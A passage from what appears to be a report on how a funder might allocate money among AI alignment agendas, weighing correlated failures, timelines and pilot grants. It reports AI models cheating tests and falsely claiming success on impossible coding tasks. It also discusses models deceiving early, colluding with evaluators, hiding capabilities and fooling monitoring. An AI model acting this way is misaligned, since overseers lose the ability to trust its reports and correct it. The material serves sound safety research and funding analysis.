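The three successful pairs were also the most capable, which is a hopeful sign for an agenda meant for stronger systems. Almost all the benefit came from a single critique, so a developer may not need a full debate once training is over. But in the earlier experiments with oversight games, oversight succeeded less often as the gap in capability between the overseen system and its weaker overseer grew.

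### What theory has contributed

Foundational theory has produced proofs and proposals, including debate, which was proposed in 2018. Theorists have since tried to fix debate's weaknesses. One is that an honest debater might need far more computing power than any real system has. A 2023 result describes a form of debate in which the computation the honest side needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and a dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more. A dishonest debater could also hide an error in an argument too complicated for anyone to check, a risk that a 2025 protocol aims to reduce.

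These results apply to idealised debaters and judges, whereas the real judge in Kenton's experiment preferred longer criticism whether or not it was right. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical analysis which found that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and which suggested that a varied jury might help. When they tested juries themselves, they found the largest improvement among people who voted and none for AI models.

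Theory is probably most useful at present when it identifies a weakness and suggests a remedy that experimenters can test, as it did here. It's hard to say how much credit theory deserves for this remedy, because juries are an old idea and experimenters might have tried them anyway. Negative results are easier to credit to theory. The proof cited by Großmann shows that a general procedure for verifying alignment is impossible, which no experiment could have shown. But no theorist has yet given a developer a guarantee that holds for a real model and a real judge.

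### What remains untested

The table lists the best result for each agenda and the step in its theory of change that most needs evidence.

| Agenda | Best demonstrated use | What it has not shown | Step still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Revealing unspoken awareness of tests and tracing a fault to its training data | That it can reliably find a hidden goal, or rule one out | It works on much stronger models |
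| Scalable oversight | Keeping accuracy stable when a weaker model judges maths | That it works where nobody can check the answers | Developers use it |
| Learning from AI feedback | Training commercial models with fewer human raters | That a weaker judge stays reliable through long training | It works on much stronger models |
| Foundational theory | Suggesting protocols and weaknesses for others to test | A guarantee that covers a real model | The tool works |

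A funder can use the record to revise the estimate for each step separately. In the running example, suppose the recent audits raise the chance that interpretability's tool works from 0.8 to 0.9, and the chance that developers use it from 0.7 to 0.9. Interpretability's overall chance of success then rises from 0.20 to 0.28, the same as for learning from AI feedback.

But the funder shouldn't simply put 0.28 into the calculation. The audits are good evidence that developers will use interpretability, since Anthropic already does so at its own expense. But because Anthropic is already paying for it, the chance that a grant adds may not have risen at all. Companies also choose which results about their own models to publish, so successes are likely to be over-represented.

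### Why success today says little about later models

Researchers develop their methods on today's models and drop the ones that fail, so a published method will usually work on today's models whether or not it will work on later ones. Most of today's models also aren't trying to defeat the method. A more capable system might hide its aims better, or reason in a form that current tools can't read. Monitoring written reasoning is a warning that a method's success may not last, because it was easy to use and effective on Gemini 2.5 Pro but looks less secure on a model released about a year later.

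The running example shows how little one success should change. Start from its 0.5 chance that today's methods carry over to much stronger systems, and suppose that an oversight experiment on a current model would succeed with a chance of 0.9 if they do and 0.8 if they don't. (These figures are illustrative.) After a success, the chance that the methods carry over is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

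After a failure, the chance would be 0.33. Neither result would change the second grant, because interpretability remains the best agenda to pair with scalable oversight unless the chance is above 0.56 or below 0.15.

A test across generations of models would be more informative. Researchers could fix a method and its pass mark in advance, then apply the method unchanged to the next model. If the method has a 0.9 chance of passing when today's methods carry over and a 0.5 chance when they don't, a pass would raise the probability of carryover to 0.64. This could change the funder's decision, because learning from AI feedback would then be the better second grant.

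Existing results come close to such a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their natural-language method on three Claude models of different strength. On Opus 4.6, the strongest, the reconstructions were less accurate than on the two smaller models, but the explanations scored best on four of five measures of usefulness. The researchers used different amounts of training for each model, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the model's strength. Repeating the comparison with equal training would cost more, but it would test the step funders know least about.

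## How far alignment agendas fail together

In the running example, interpretability gets the second grant because scalable oversight and learning from AI feedback both depend on today's methods carrying over to much stronger systems. Real agendas may not share weaknesses in the same pattern. Nobody has measured how often they fail together, and the most direct evidence is a table that two researchers filled in based on their own arguments.

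### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines defence in depth, which means combining several safety methods so that one can fail without disaster. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that chance is 10%, the same as for a single method.

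The study covers learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback and debate. It also covers representation engineering, which alters patterns of activity inside a model and stands in for interpretability as a whole. The remaining techniques are less familiar:

- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
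- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system to reproduce the combined result. They then repeat the process.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals in the world.

Dung and Mai then asked whether each of these conditions could defeat each technique:

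- Cost: developers can't or won't pay what the technique takes in money or performance.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- Early deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people who use one of them to check another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
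- Hard checking: judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it.
- Bad generalisation: a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

"Yes" in the table means that the condition might defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
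| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

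Each entry rests on a short argument. Companies already use AI feedback, so cost is not an obstacle. The method is vulnerable to a sudden jump in capability, because Dung and Mai knew of no case in which it had worked with an evaluator much weaker than the model being judged. The evaluator and the model might also collude.

Early deception would not defeat debate, because theorists have proved that honest debaters can win under ideal conditions. But people might be unable to follow a debate between systems much smarter than they are, just as a gorilla couldn't judge a debate between humans.

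Representation engineering avoids most of the problems on the list because it acts directly on the patterns that drive a model's behaviour. But developers apply it after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that had already learned to deceive might evade it. Training a model against such a tool might also make the model better at deceiving.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses apart from putting their developers at a competitive disadvantage. A Scientist AI would probably be less capable than an ordinary model for the foreseeable future, and amplification needs a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai expect companies to avoid both for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects pursue them instead.

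### Counting the overlaps

The next table counts the conditions that threaten both techniques in a pair, leaving out the unclear entries.

| Pair | Shared weaknesses |
|---|---|
| AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | 6 |
| AI feedback and debate | 5 |
| AI feedback and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |
| Debate and iterated amplification | 1 |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 0 |

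Debate has five definite weaknesses, and all of them are also weaknesses of AI feedback. A funder who already supports debate would therefore get no protection against them by adding AI feedback, though AI feedback would still be available if debate turned out to cost too much. Representation engineering would help with four of the five. The exception is bad generalisation, which threatens both it and debate.

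Pairing representation engineering with AI feedback works no better, because the two weaknesses of representation engineering, early deception and bad generalisation, also threaten AI feedback. They threaten human feedback and weak-to-strong training too.

This is roughly the pattern in the running example, where interpretability is the better partner for oversight. But the result depends on which oversight project the funder supports. Dung and Mai also class weak-to-strong training as scalable oversight, and it has the same six weaknesses as AI feedback. They didn't assess foundational theory. They did assess Scientist AI, but it is a proposal for one kind of system, not a theory meant to hold for any design.

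Funders must also consider whether developers could use two techniques together. Representation engineering fits easily into how companies now train models. Debate and iterated amplification, however, assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities before they are aligned. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on adding debate to ordinary training. In an early experiment of this kind by Kenton and colleagues, debate kept a Gemini model's accuracy stable on maths problems.

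### How much the count can bear

Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and their text and table disagree in three places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as having neither weakness. If the text is right, amplification shares three weaknesses with AI feedback instead of one. They also describe capability jumps as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text but mark this as unclear in the table. In their closing discussion, they list early deception as representation engineering's only weakness, but the table and the detailed analysis also include bad generalisation, the only weakness it shares with debate.

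The choice of conditions also favours interpretability. Collusion and work that is hard to check are problems for methods in which one party judges another's output, so they could hardly apply to representation engineering. Dung and Mai mention that representation engineering might fail if dangerous behaviour doesn't correspond to stable patterns inside the model, but they left out conditions that threaten only one family of techniques. The "No" for representation engineering under capability jumps is also doubtful, because researchers have done the least testing of whether interpretability works on much stronger models. Changing that entry would double representation engineering's overlap with debate.

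Even a perfect table of shared weaknesses wouldn't measure correlation, because some weaknesses are much more likely to occur than others. Suppose, for illustration, that two agendas share five weaknesses, each of which has an independent 2% chance of occurring and would defeat both agendas. Together, those weaknesses would defeat the pair less than 10% of the time. A single shared weakness with a 40% chance of occurring would defeat a pair far more often. Bad generalisation could be a weakness of that kind, since it threatens six of the seven techniques.

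Two techniques can also share a weakness without being equally affected by it. The table lists "Yes" for hard checking under both AI feedback and debate, but in the Gemini experiment, debate performed much better than AI feedback when the judge often made mistakes.

### The argument that most agendas miss the main problem

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a single event, which he calls a "sharp left turn", could defeat most current agendas. In this event, an AI system's abilities suddenly start to work in many areas it never trained on, but its alignment doesn't extend to them. In 2022 he went through more than a dozen plans and argued that few of them even tried to deal with this problem. He compares it to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, yet people invented birth control once they became clever enough.

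Soares gives two reasons why methods that had worked until then might fail. The system might gain its new abilities outside training, much as people learn from books instead of genes, so developers couldn't correct it by adjusting the training. It might also develop new concepts that existing tools can't read. He imagines researchers who scan animals' brains throughout evolution. They come to understand vision quite well, but their tools are useless when the animals start doing abstract mathematics.

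He still wants people to put more effort into interpretability. He thinks it could solve the central problem by itself only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the system's design made it easy to direct, and researchers understood the system well enough to direct it. He is sceptical of all three, but expects interpretability to make other plans work better. He also supports some theoretical research that he expects to fail, because it would solve much of the problem if its main hypothesis were true. He writes that he would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing "a hundred pretty-uncorrelated agendas" of this kind.

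On this view, a funder should ask whether an agenda would solve the central problem if it achieved all its goals. Many agendas with a good chance of achieving their goals would fail that test. When *q*, the chance that today's methods carry over, is below about 0.15, Soares's preferences also match the best pair in the running example, interpretability and foundational theory.

Soares's critics mostly doubt that a sharp left turn will happen. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he favours don't do much about one, but said this was mainly because he didn't expect it. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. If a sharp left turn were the only thing that could stop today's methods from carrying over, Ngo's figure would put *q* at 0.8. AI feedback would then become the best agenda to pair with oversight, so the dispute could determine where £20 million goes.

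Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, objected that Soares's arguments were too vague to guide research. He prefers to take a specific proposal, find a specific case where it fails, and repair it. If a sharp left turn were the common cause of many such failures, he would expect to keep running into it, and he hadn't yet. Another researcher replied that stating the problem precisely may be the hardest part of solving it, in which case people who work only on clearly stated problems will never reach it.

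Evidence from current models is unlikely to settle this. Soares doesn't expect much more warning before the turn than people already had in 2022, so the good behaviour of today's models is only weak evidence against his view. That makes the view hard to refute and hard for a funder to act on, because no affordable experiment would give the funder reason to abandon it.

### Models that are not yet capable enough to do great harm

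The limited capabilities of AI models, more than alignment research, may explain why no catastrophe has happened so far. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They based this fairly brief review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but removed nothing.

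If they are right, a period without disasters is poor evidence that any agenda works, let alone that several work independently. Every method would also be benefiting from the same temporary condition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that Anthropic is unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment, and that some of the possible harm would probably be contained. These claims could fail together, because a model that could hide its capabilities might also be able to fool the alignment tests and the monitoring. Anthropic lists a sudden change in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its argument.

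Those limits on capability may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI systems that automate AI research.

### When the same AI does the research

Automation could make agendas that rest on different ideas fail together. If one AI model designs the interpretability experiments, writes the proofs about debate and reviews both, a flaw in that model can affect all of that work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, argues that this could happen even if the model isn't trying to sabotage anything.

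Copies of a model share their training data and any bias in the program that scored their answers. The people who review their work also share biases, and training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Many studies may also rely on the same assumption. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models form a personality.

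The difference this makes can be very large. Suppose that before reading the studies, a developer gives scheming a 50% chance, and that each result is twice as likely if the model is honest. Ten independent results would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. If all ten depend so heavily on the shared assumption that together they are worth only one result, the chance is still 33%. (These figures are also illustrative.)

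Such dependence can be hard to see. Studies can be dependent as a group even when no two are correlated, and a new model ability can connect results that used to be independent. For example, many studies might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If a later model learned to do so, they would all become unreliable at once.

Scalable oversight doesn't yet solve this problem. Methods such as debate break a question into smaller ones that a person can check, but they assume that the answers are easy to combine. This assumption is reasonable for a chain of logical steps, though much less so when the answers are probabilities that depend on one another.

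This argument is about what might happen, and it is supported by examples of dishonest work but not by a measurement of correlated errors. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Those figures measure how often a model makes one kind of error, but not whether its errors match across research agendas. A funder could reduce the danger at modest cost by asking grantees in different agendas to use AI models from different companies, though models trained on much the same text may still make some of the same mistakes.

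### The amyloid hypothesis

Alzheimer's research is a useful historical test because many companies spent decades relying on the same idea. People who die of the disease have clumps of a protein called beta-amyloid in their brains, and according to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up causes the disease. Genetic and biochemical evidence supported the hypothesis, and much of the search for a drug was based on it. By 2014, about half a dozen large, expensive trials of the idea had failed. Researchers had run far fewer projects and trials on the main alternatives, inflammation in the brain and another protein called tau.

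Glorioso's *The Alzheimer's Pipeline Is Finally Catching Up to the Biology* cites an analysis that found a 99.6% failure rate for Alzheimer's drugs in trials from 2002 to 2012, compared with 81% for cancer drugs. Wong and colleagues counted differently and found a much higher failure rate for cancer. A high failure rate doesn't prove that the drugs failed for a common reason, because drugs based on unrelated ideas could do just as badly if the disease were hard enough to treat.

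In 2014 the economist Andrew Lo, the neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik and two colleagues proposed testing many explanations of Alzheimer's at once. *A Cure for Alzheimer’s Requires a Parallel Team Effort* (Cohen, 2014) contrasts this with the usual approach of trying one idea after another. If a drug takes 13 years to develop and has a 5% chance of success, developing drugs one at a time would take 260 years on average to produce one that worked. Alzforum reported that Lo's plan called for 64 parallel projects at a cost of more than $38 billion.

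The team simulated the fund with different chances of success and different correlations between projects. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 64 projects succeeds.

| Chance for each project | No correlation | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 90% | 69% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 46% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 62% |

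If each project has a 5% chance of success and the correlation between projects is 0.8, the overall chance of success is 40%. Tripling every project's chance would raise the overall chance to 62%, while halving the correlation instead would raise it to 69%. When projects are very similar, a funder can therefore do more good by finding different ones than by finding ones more likely to succeed.

Two members of the team also estimated each project's chance of success and the correlation for each of the 2,016 pairs. On those estimates, the fund had an 87% chance of at least one success, but investors would lose an average of 14.3% a year. The team concluded that governments would have to help pay, since they would save enormous sums on care if a drug worked.

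Even this deliberately varied list leaned heavily on amyloid, which accounted for 26 of the 64 projects, including every project the team rated above low for scientific support. Ideas that few people have studied have little evidence behind them, so a funder who requires good evidence will keep choosing popular ones. Foundational theory is at a similar disadvantage.

The crowded bet on amyloid later succeeded in part. US regulators fully approved the anti-amyloid antibodies lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed patients' decline by about 27% over 18 months. The benefit is real but modest, and neither drug stops Alzheimer's disease.

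These approvals are a reason not to give up on an entire agenda after its first failures. Lo's team assumed a correlation of 0.9 between projects of the same narrow type. At that correlation, one failure would reduce a similar drug's chance of success from 13% to about 1%, and a company might reasonably have stopped. But the successful antibodies mostly target different forms of amyloid from the ones that failed, and their makers tested them on patients at an earlier stage of the disease. Projects that share a hypothesis can still differ in a detail that decides the outcome, and this may also be true of sparse autoencoders and other interpretability tools.

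Nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if companies had spent more of it on tau or inflammation, so the approvals don't show that concentrating on amyloid was wise. Alignment funders may also have less time. If researchers need decades to find out which version of their main idea works, they could finish too late.

### What would measure the correlation

To measure how far alignment agendas fail together, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a failure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. If several methods all passed such a benchmark, that would be little evidence that they work.

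The most useful data would come from trying several methods on the same models. Researchers already plant hidden goals in models to see whether auditors can find them. They could make many such models and test each one with interpretability, debate, an AI evaluator and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. They would need to publish each method's result on each model, because average success rates don't show whether the methods miss the same cases.

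For example, suppose that each of 200 models has a fault, which debate misses in 60 models and an interpretability tool misses in 50. If the misses were independent, both methods would miss the fault in about 15 models. If they both miss it in the same 40, the correlation is about 0.63, and the tool catches only a third of the faults that debate misses instead of three-quarters. For a funder choosing a method to pair with debate, that share matters more than the tool's overall success rate.

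Researchers could test Dung and Mai's table column by column by planting a different kind of fault in each of several groups of models. One group might learn to deceive early in training, another might collude with its evaluator, and a third might behave badly only in unfamiliar situations. Comparing methods within each group would show which "Yes" entries are serious. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and no test on today's models can reproduce a sharp left turn.

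Researchers could cover some of what planted faults can't by testing several methods on successive generations of models and checking whether they stop working at the same point. Each company releases only a few major models a year, so estimating a correlation this way would take a long time. But if three unrelated methods all failed on one new model, a funder would have good reason to reconsider right away.

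Until such data exist, funders can ask their advisers for more than the usual estimate of each agenda's chance of success. Advisers could also estimate the chance that interpretability would succeed if oversight had already failed, and explain what they think would have caused the failure. Lo's team did this with two experts for 2,016 pairs of drug projects, while four alignment agendas would require estimates for only six pairs.

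## Whether early work can pay off in time, and whether funders stop what fails

In the running example, a funder pays for a £2 million pilot for foundational theory and funds the full programme only if the pilot goes well. This plan has a net value of £10.4 million under three optimistic assumptions: any success comes early enough for developers to use, the pilot never gives a misleading result, and the funder stops after a bad one.

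### How the pilot loses its value

Suppose the full programme might succeed only after developers have built the systems that the theory should have made safe. If *L* is the chance of this, then in millions of pounds the plan is worth

−2 + 0.2 × ((1 − *L*) × 0.4 × 200 − 18)

The result is zero when *L* is 0.65. A funder can therefore think theory will probably come too late and still have good reason to pay for the pilot. The formula assumes the funder spends the £18 million before learning that time has run out. A funder who learned this before the second payment could keep the money, and the plan would then break even when *L* is about 0.84.

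Pilots can also mislead. An elegant early theorem may lead nowhere, and a good idea may start slowly. Suppose the pilot reads "promising" for 80% of promising agendas and 30% of the others. The funder then gets a promising reading 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% of the time, and six in ten of those readings are wrong. The chance of success after a promising reading is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the plan is worth

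−2 + 0.4 × (0.16 × 200 − 18) = +3.6

False alarms account for about £4.3 million of the fall in value and missed opportunities for £2.5 million. With the noisy pilot, the plan also breaks even at a much lower chance that results come too late, 28%. The table gives the plan's value in millions of pounds, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Chance that results come too late | Accurate pilot | Noisy pilot |
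|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.4 | +3.6 |
| 1 in 5 | +7.2 | +1.0 |
| 1 in 3 | +5.1 | −0.7 |
| 1 in 2 | +2.4 | −2.0 |

In the last row, even a promising result from the noisy pilot would not justify spending another £18 million, so the funder loses the £2 million.

The noisy pilot does even worse if the funder already supports scalable oversight and interpretability, because a success in theory then adds less. It loses about £1.9 million even with no deadline.

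A funder who never stops gains nothing from a pilot, however accurate it is. The funder always spends £20 million for a 0.08 chance of success, an expected loss of £4 million, the same as with the original grant. Most funders would stop some of the time. The plan breaks even if the funder carries on after 72% of bad results with the accurate pilot, or 47% with the noisy one.

### When early labour helps most

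The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people see distant threats poorly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy mattered more. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it is done.

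Ord gave four reasons why other things often aren't equal:

- **Course setting.** Changing direction does more good the earlier it happens.
- **Self-improvement.** People who learn a skill early have longer to use it.
- **Growth.** Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting others early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some work has to happen in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

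He thought it quite plausible that research on a specific problem in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as ordinary work.

On this argument, the two stages of the theory plan deserve separate treatment. The pilot is mostly course setting, and Ord made an exception for early research that shows people what to focus on. The full programme is the kind of direct work that he would have left until later, unless its serial depth is large. That may well be so for foundational theory, where one result often depends on the last and a larger budget can't always speed things up. But serial depth was the reason Ord felt least sure of, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most. (Gan's model, by contrast, favours early spending on safety.)

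When Ord wrote, surveyed experts gave 2040 as their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. He advised the movement to spend the next decade mainly on growth and direction, and to do more of the specific research after that. That decade is over, so by his schedule the movement should now do more of the research.

In *Broad Timelines*, written in March 2026, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five, and so estimates that a project that takes five years to pay off keeps roughly 80% of its value. On that figure, both versions of the pilot are worth funding.

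Ord lists foundational research, new research fields and the training of students among work that can pay off well after several years. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that it pays off too late. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has special advantages because it is more concrete, more neglected and would help when society is least prepared, but he rejected the blanket advice to do only that work.

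### Forecasts that conflict

Other forecasters would give a funder very different values of *L*. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He also saw meaningful risks within six to twelve months, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing goals are in charge and people who want to stop them can't.

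In an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the risk of a takeover in that year at closer to 10% than to 1%.

A large panel of forecasters expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of its happening by 2039, which makes the overall chance roughly 20% (0.25 × 0.8).

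These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different events. The panel's forecast is for a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and does at least 90% of the useful tasks in every such occupation. A system could be dangerous without meeting any of those conditions. For example, a company might keep it for internal use, or it might be very good at hacking but poor at accountancy. A funder who took 2050 as the deadline for alignment research would be assuming that nothing dangerous can happen before AI meets the panel's conditions.

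The panel may also have been too cautious about near-term progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were between three and four hours. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes. This one result is weak evidence about 2050, but it is a reason to give the panel's later dates less weight.

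Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have long represented short and long AI timelines, respectively. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50% that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
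|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | About 33% within a year |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | About 20% within five years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Roughly 20% by 2039 |

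Suppose the theory programme could deliver just before each forecaster's date, but would be too late if the event came first. The noisy pilot would then be worth funding on the figures from Erdil, Ord and the panel, but not on those from Christiano or Kokotajlo. The accurate pilot would be worth funding on all of them, unless Kokotajlo's "over 50%" means more than 65%. A funder might gain more from improving the pilot than from commissioning another forecast. With no deadline, it would be worth paying up to £6.8 million extra to turn the noisy pilot into the accurate one. Outside mathematicians could check the pilot's results for far less, though this would not remove all the noise.

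However, nobody expects foundational theory to be finished in a year. If it takes three years, the chance that it arrives too late must be higher than one in three by Christiano's forecast, and on his view even an accurate pilot could be a bad investment. His forecast assumes that developers don't slow down, so anyone who expects a slowdown should use a lower chance.

### If AI can do the research later

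AI may also change how long the research takes. If AI systems can soon do theory cheaply, work that people do slowly now could prove redundant. Christiano describes something similar as the current plan for alignment. In Patel's summary of his view, no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

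Resolution, the nonprofit backed by Coefficient Giving, argues that it is time to automate alignment theory because the most advanced AI systems can now make real theoretical progress, and because theory offers more ways to check an answer against the truth than experiments that chase a higher score. For example, a proof can be checked for validity, but a model can score better on a safety test without being any safer. Resolution has an interest in this argument because it is raising money to do the work.

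In the running example, the early programme changes nothing if its results are redundant or come too late. Suppose there is a one in three chance that theory comes too late and, if it doesn't, a 40% chance that AI would have produced the same result anyway. The programme then has a 60% chance of changing nothing, and the accurate pilot is worth only £0.8 million.

But cheap research labour also makes it cheaper to act on a good pilot. If AI cut the cost of the full programme from £18 million to £3 million, the plan's value would rise to

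−2 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 200 − 3) = +13.4

Stopping would also matter less, because even a funder who always went on to the full programme would come out £11 million ahead. The prospect of automation is therefore a reason to avoid paying people now for a large body of routine theory, but not to avoid small investments.

The case for early human work is stronger if AI systems need help to do the research well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* separates crisp tasks, with clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding which theorem is worth proving, or whether its assumptions fit a real model, is fuzzy. Automation should make crisp work easy first, leaving fuzzy work as the bottleneck.

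The paper describes a late stage of automation in which AI systems propose new research directions and even new measures of success. People would choose among the results, much as a funding body assesses its grants. The paper lists this steering of research among the tasks that people supervise badly. Funders would therefore still have to compare agendas, and they would have far more results to judge, many of which would share errors.

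In most sciences, mistaken judgements eventually come to light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Alignment researchers can't count on discovering their mistakes in time. If they wrongly conclude that a system is safe, a company may deploy it before anyone notices the error.

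Early theorists could help by working out which questions matter and how to recognise a wrong answer. Resolution also argues that a principled approach gives researchers better filters for choosing what to pursue, and so lets them automate more. The benefit need not be large. If a later success is worth £200 million, raising its chance by one percentage point is enough to cover a £2 million grant. A funder who accepts this argument should look for theorists who write precise problem statements, test cases and standards of proof, because whoever does the later work, human or AI, could use them.

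Some researchers doubt that their own foundational work will pay off in time. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes plans to study concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Its author thinks this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and considers slowing the AI race a higher priority. The team joined Resolution partly to speed up its research with AI, but the author isn't sure how much that will help. These doubts are more persuasive coming from the author than from a critic, because the author has an incentive to make the work sound urgent.

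### Government projects that outlived their reasons

A pilot also depends on the funder being willing to act on bad news, and governments have a poor record of doing so. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines six US government programmes: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar panels and synthetic fuels.

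In an interview with Michaud, published as *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen said that only the satellite programme had proved worth its cost. She also counted solar panels as a technical success, though they had not yet led to a large industry. She called the other four programmes failures because nobody rearranged them when the technology probably wasn't going to work. She didn't fault them for making no money, since she thought a programme could reasonably spend money to find out whether something works.

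Cohen's clearest example is the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. When the programme began in the 1960s, officials expected electricity use to grow very fast, uranium to be scarce and the ordinary nuclear industry to keep booming. By 1975 none of these expectations still held. She thinks the government should have gone back to small-scale research, but it spent another eight years trying to build a demonstration plant at Clinch River in Tennessee. As the plant's estimated cost rose, officials cut the research to help pay for it.

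Congress finally ended the reactor project in 1983, after its budget office warned that the cost might exceed $4 billion. According to *How good is the government at "picking" new technologies? (2011)*, the government had by then spent $1.7 billion on blueprints, components and some site clearing. The reactor was never built.

Politics explains much of this. The Senate majority leader came from Tennessee, and the project had subcontractors all over the country. *R&D Boondoggle*, published by the Cato Institute, which generally opposes such spending, adds that supporters of a public programme may be reluctant to allow many failures because opponents will use each one as evidence against the whole programme. A private foundation has no voters to please, so it should find stopping easier. Six large programmes are also a small and unrepresentative sample.

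Cohen told Michaud that researchers know small projects don't last long, so they try to make theirs big enough to be hard to cancel. A foundation that funds many small projects should expect each recipient to have the same incentive.

If the funder in the running example kept funding the work two-thirds of the times a pilot gave bad results, the accurate pilot would be worth only £0.8 million, and the noisy one would lose about £1.5 million.

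### Cancer drugs and spare cash

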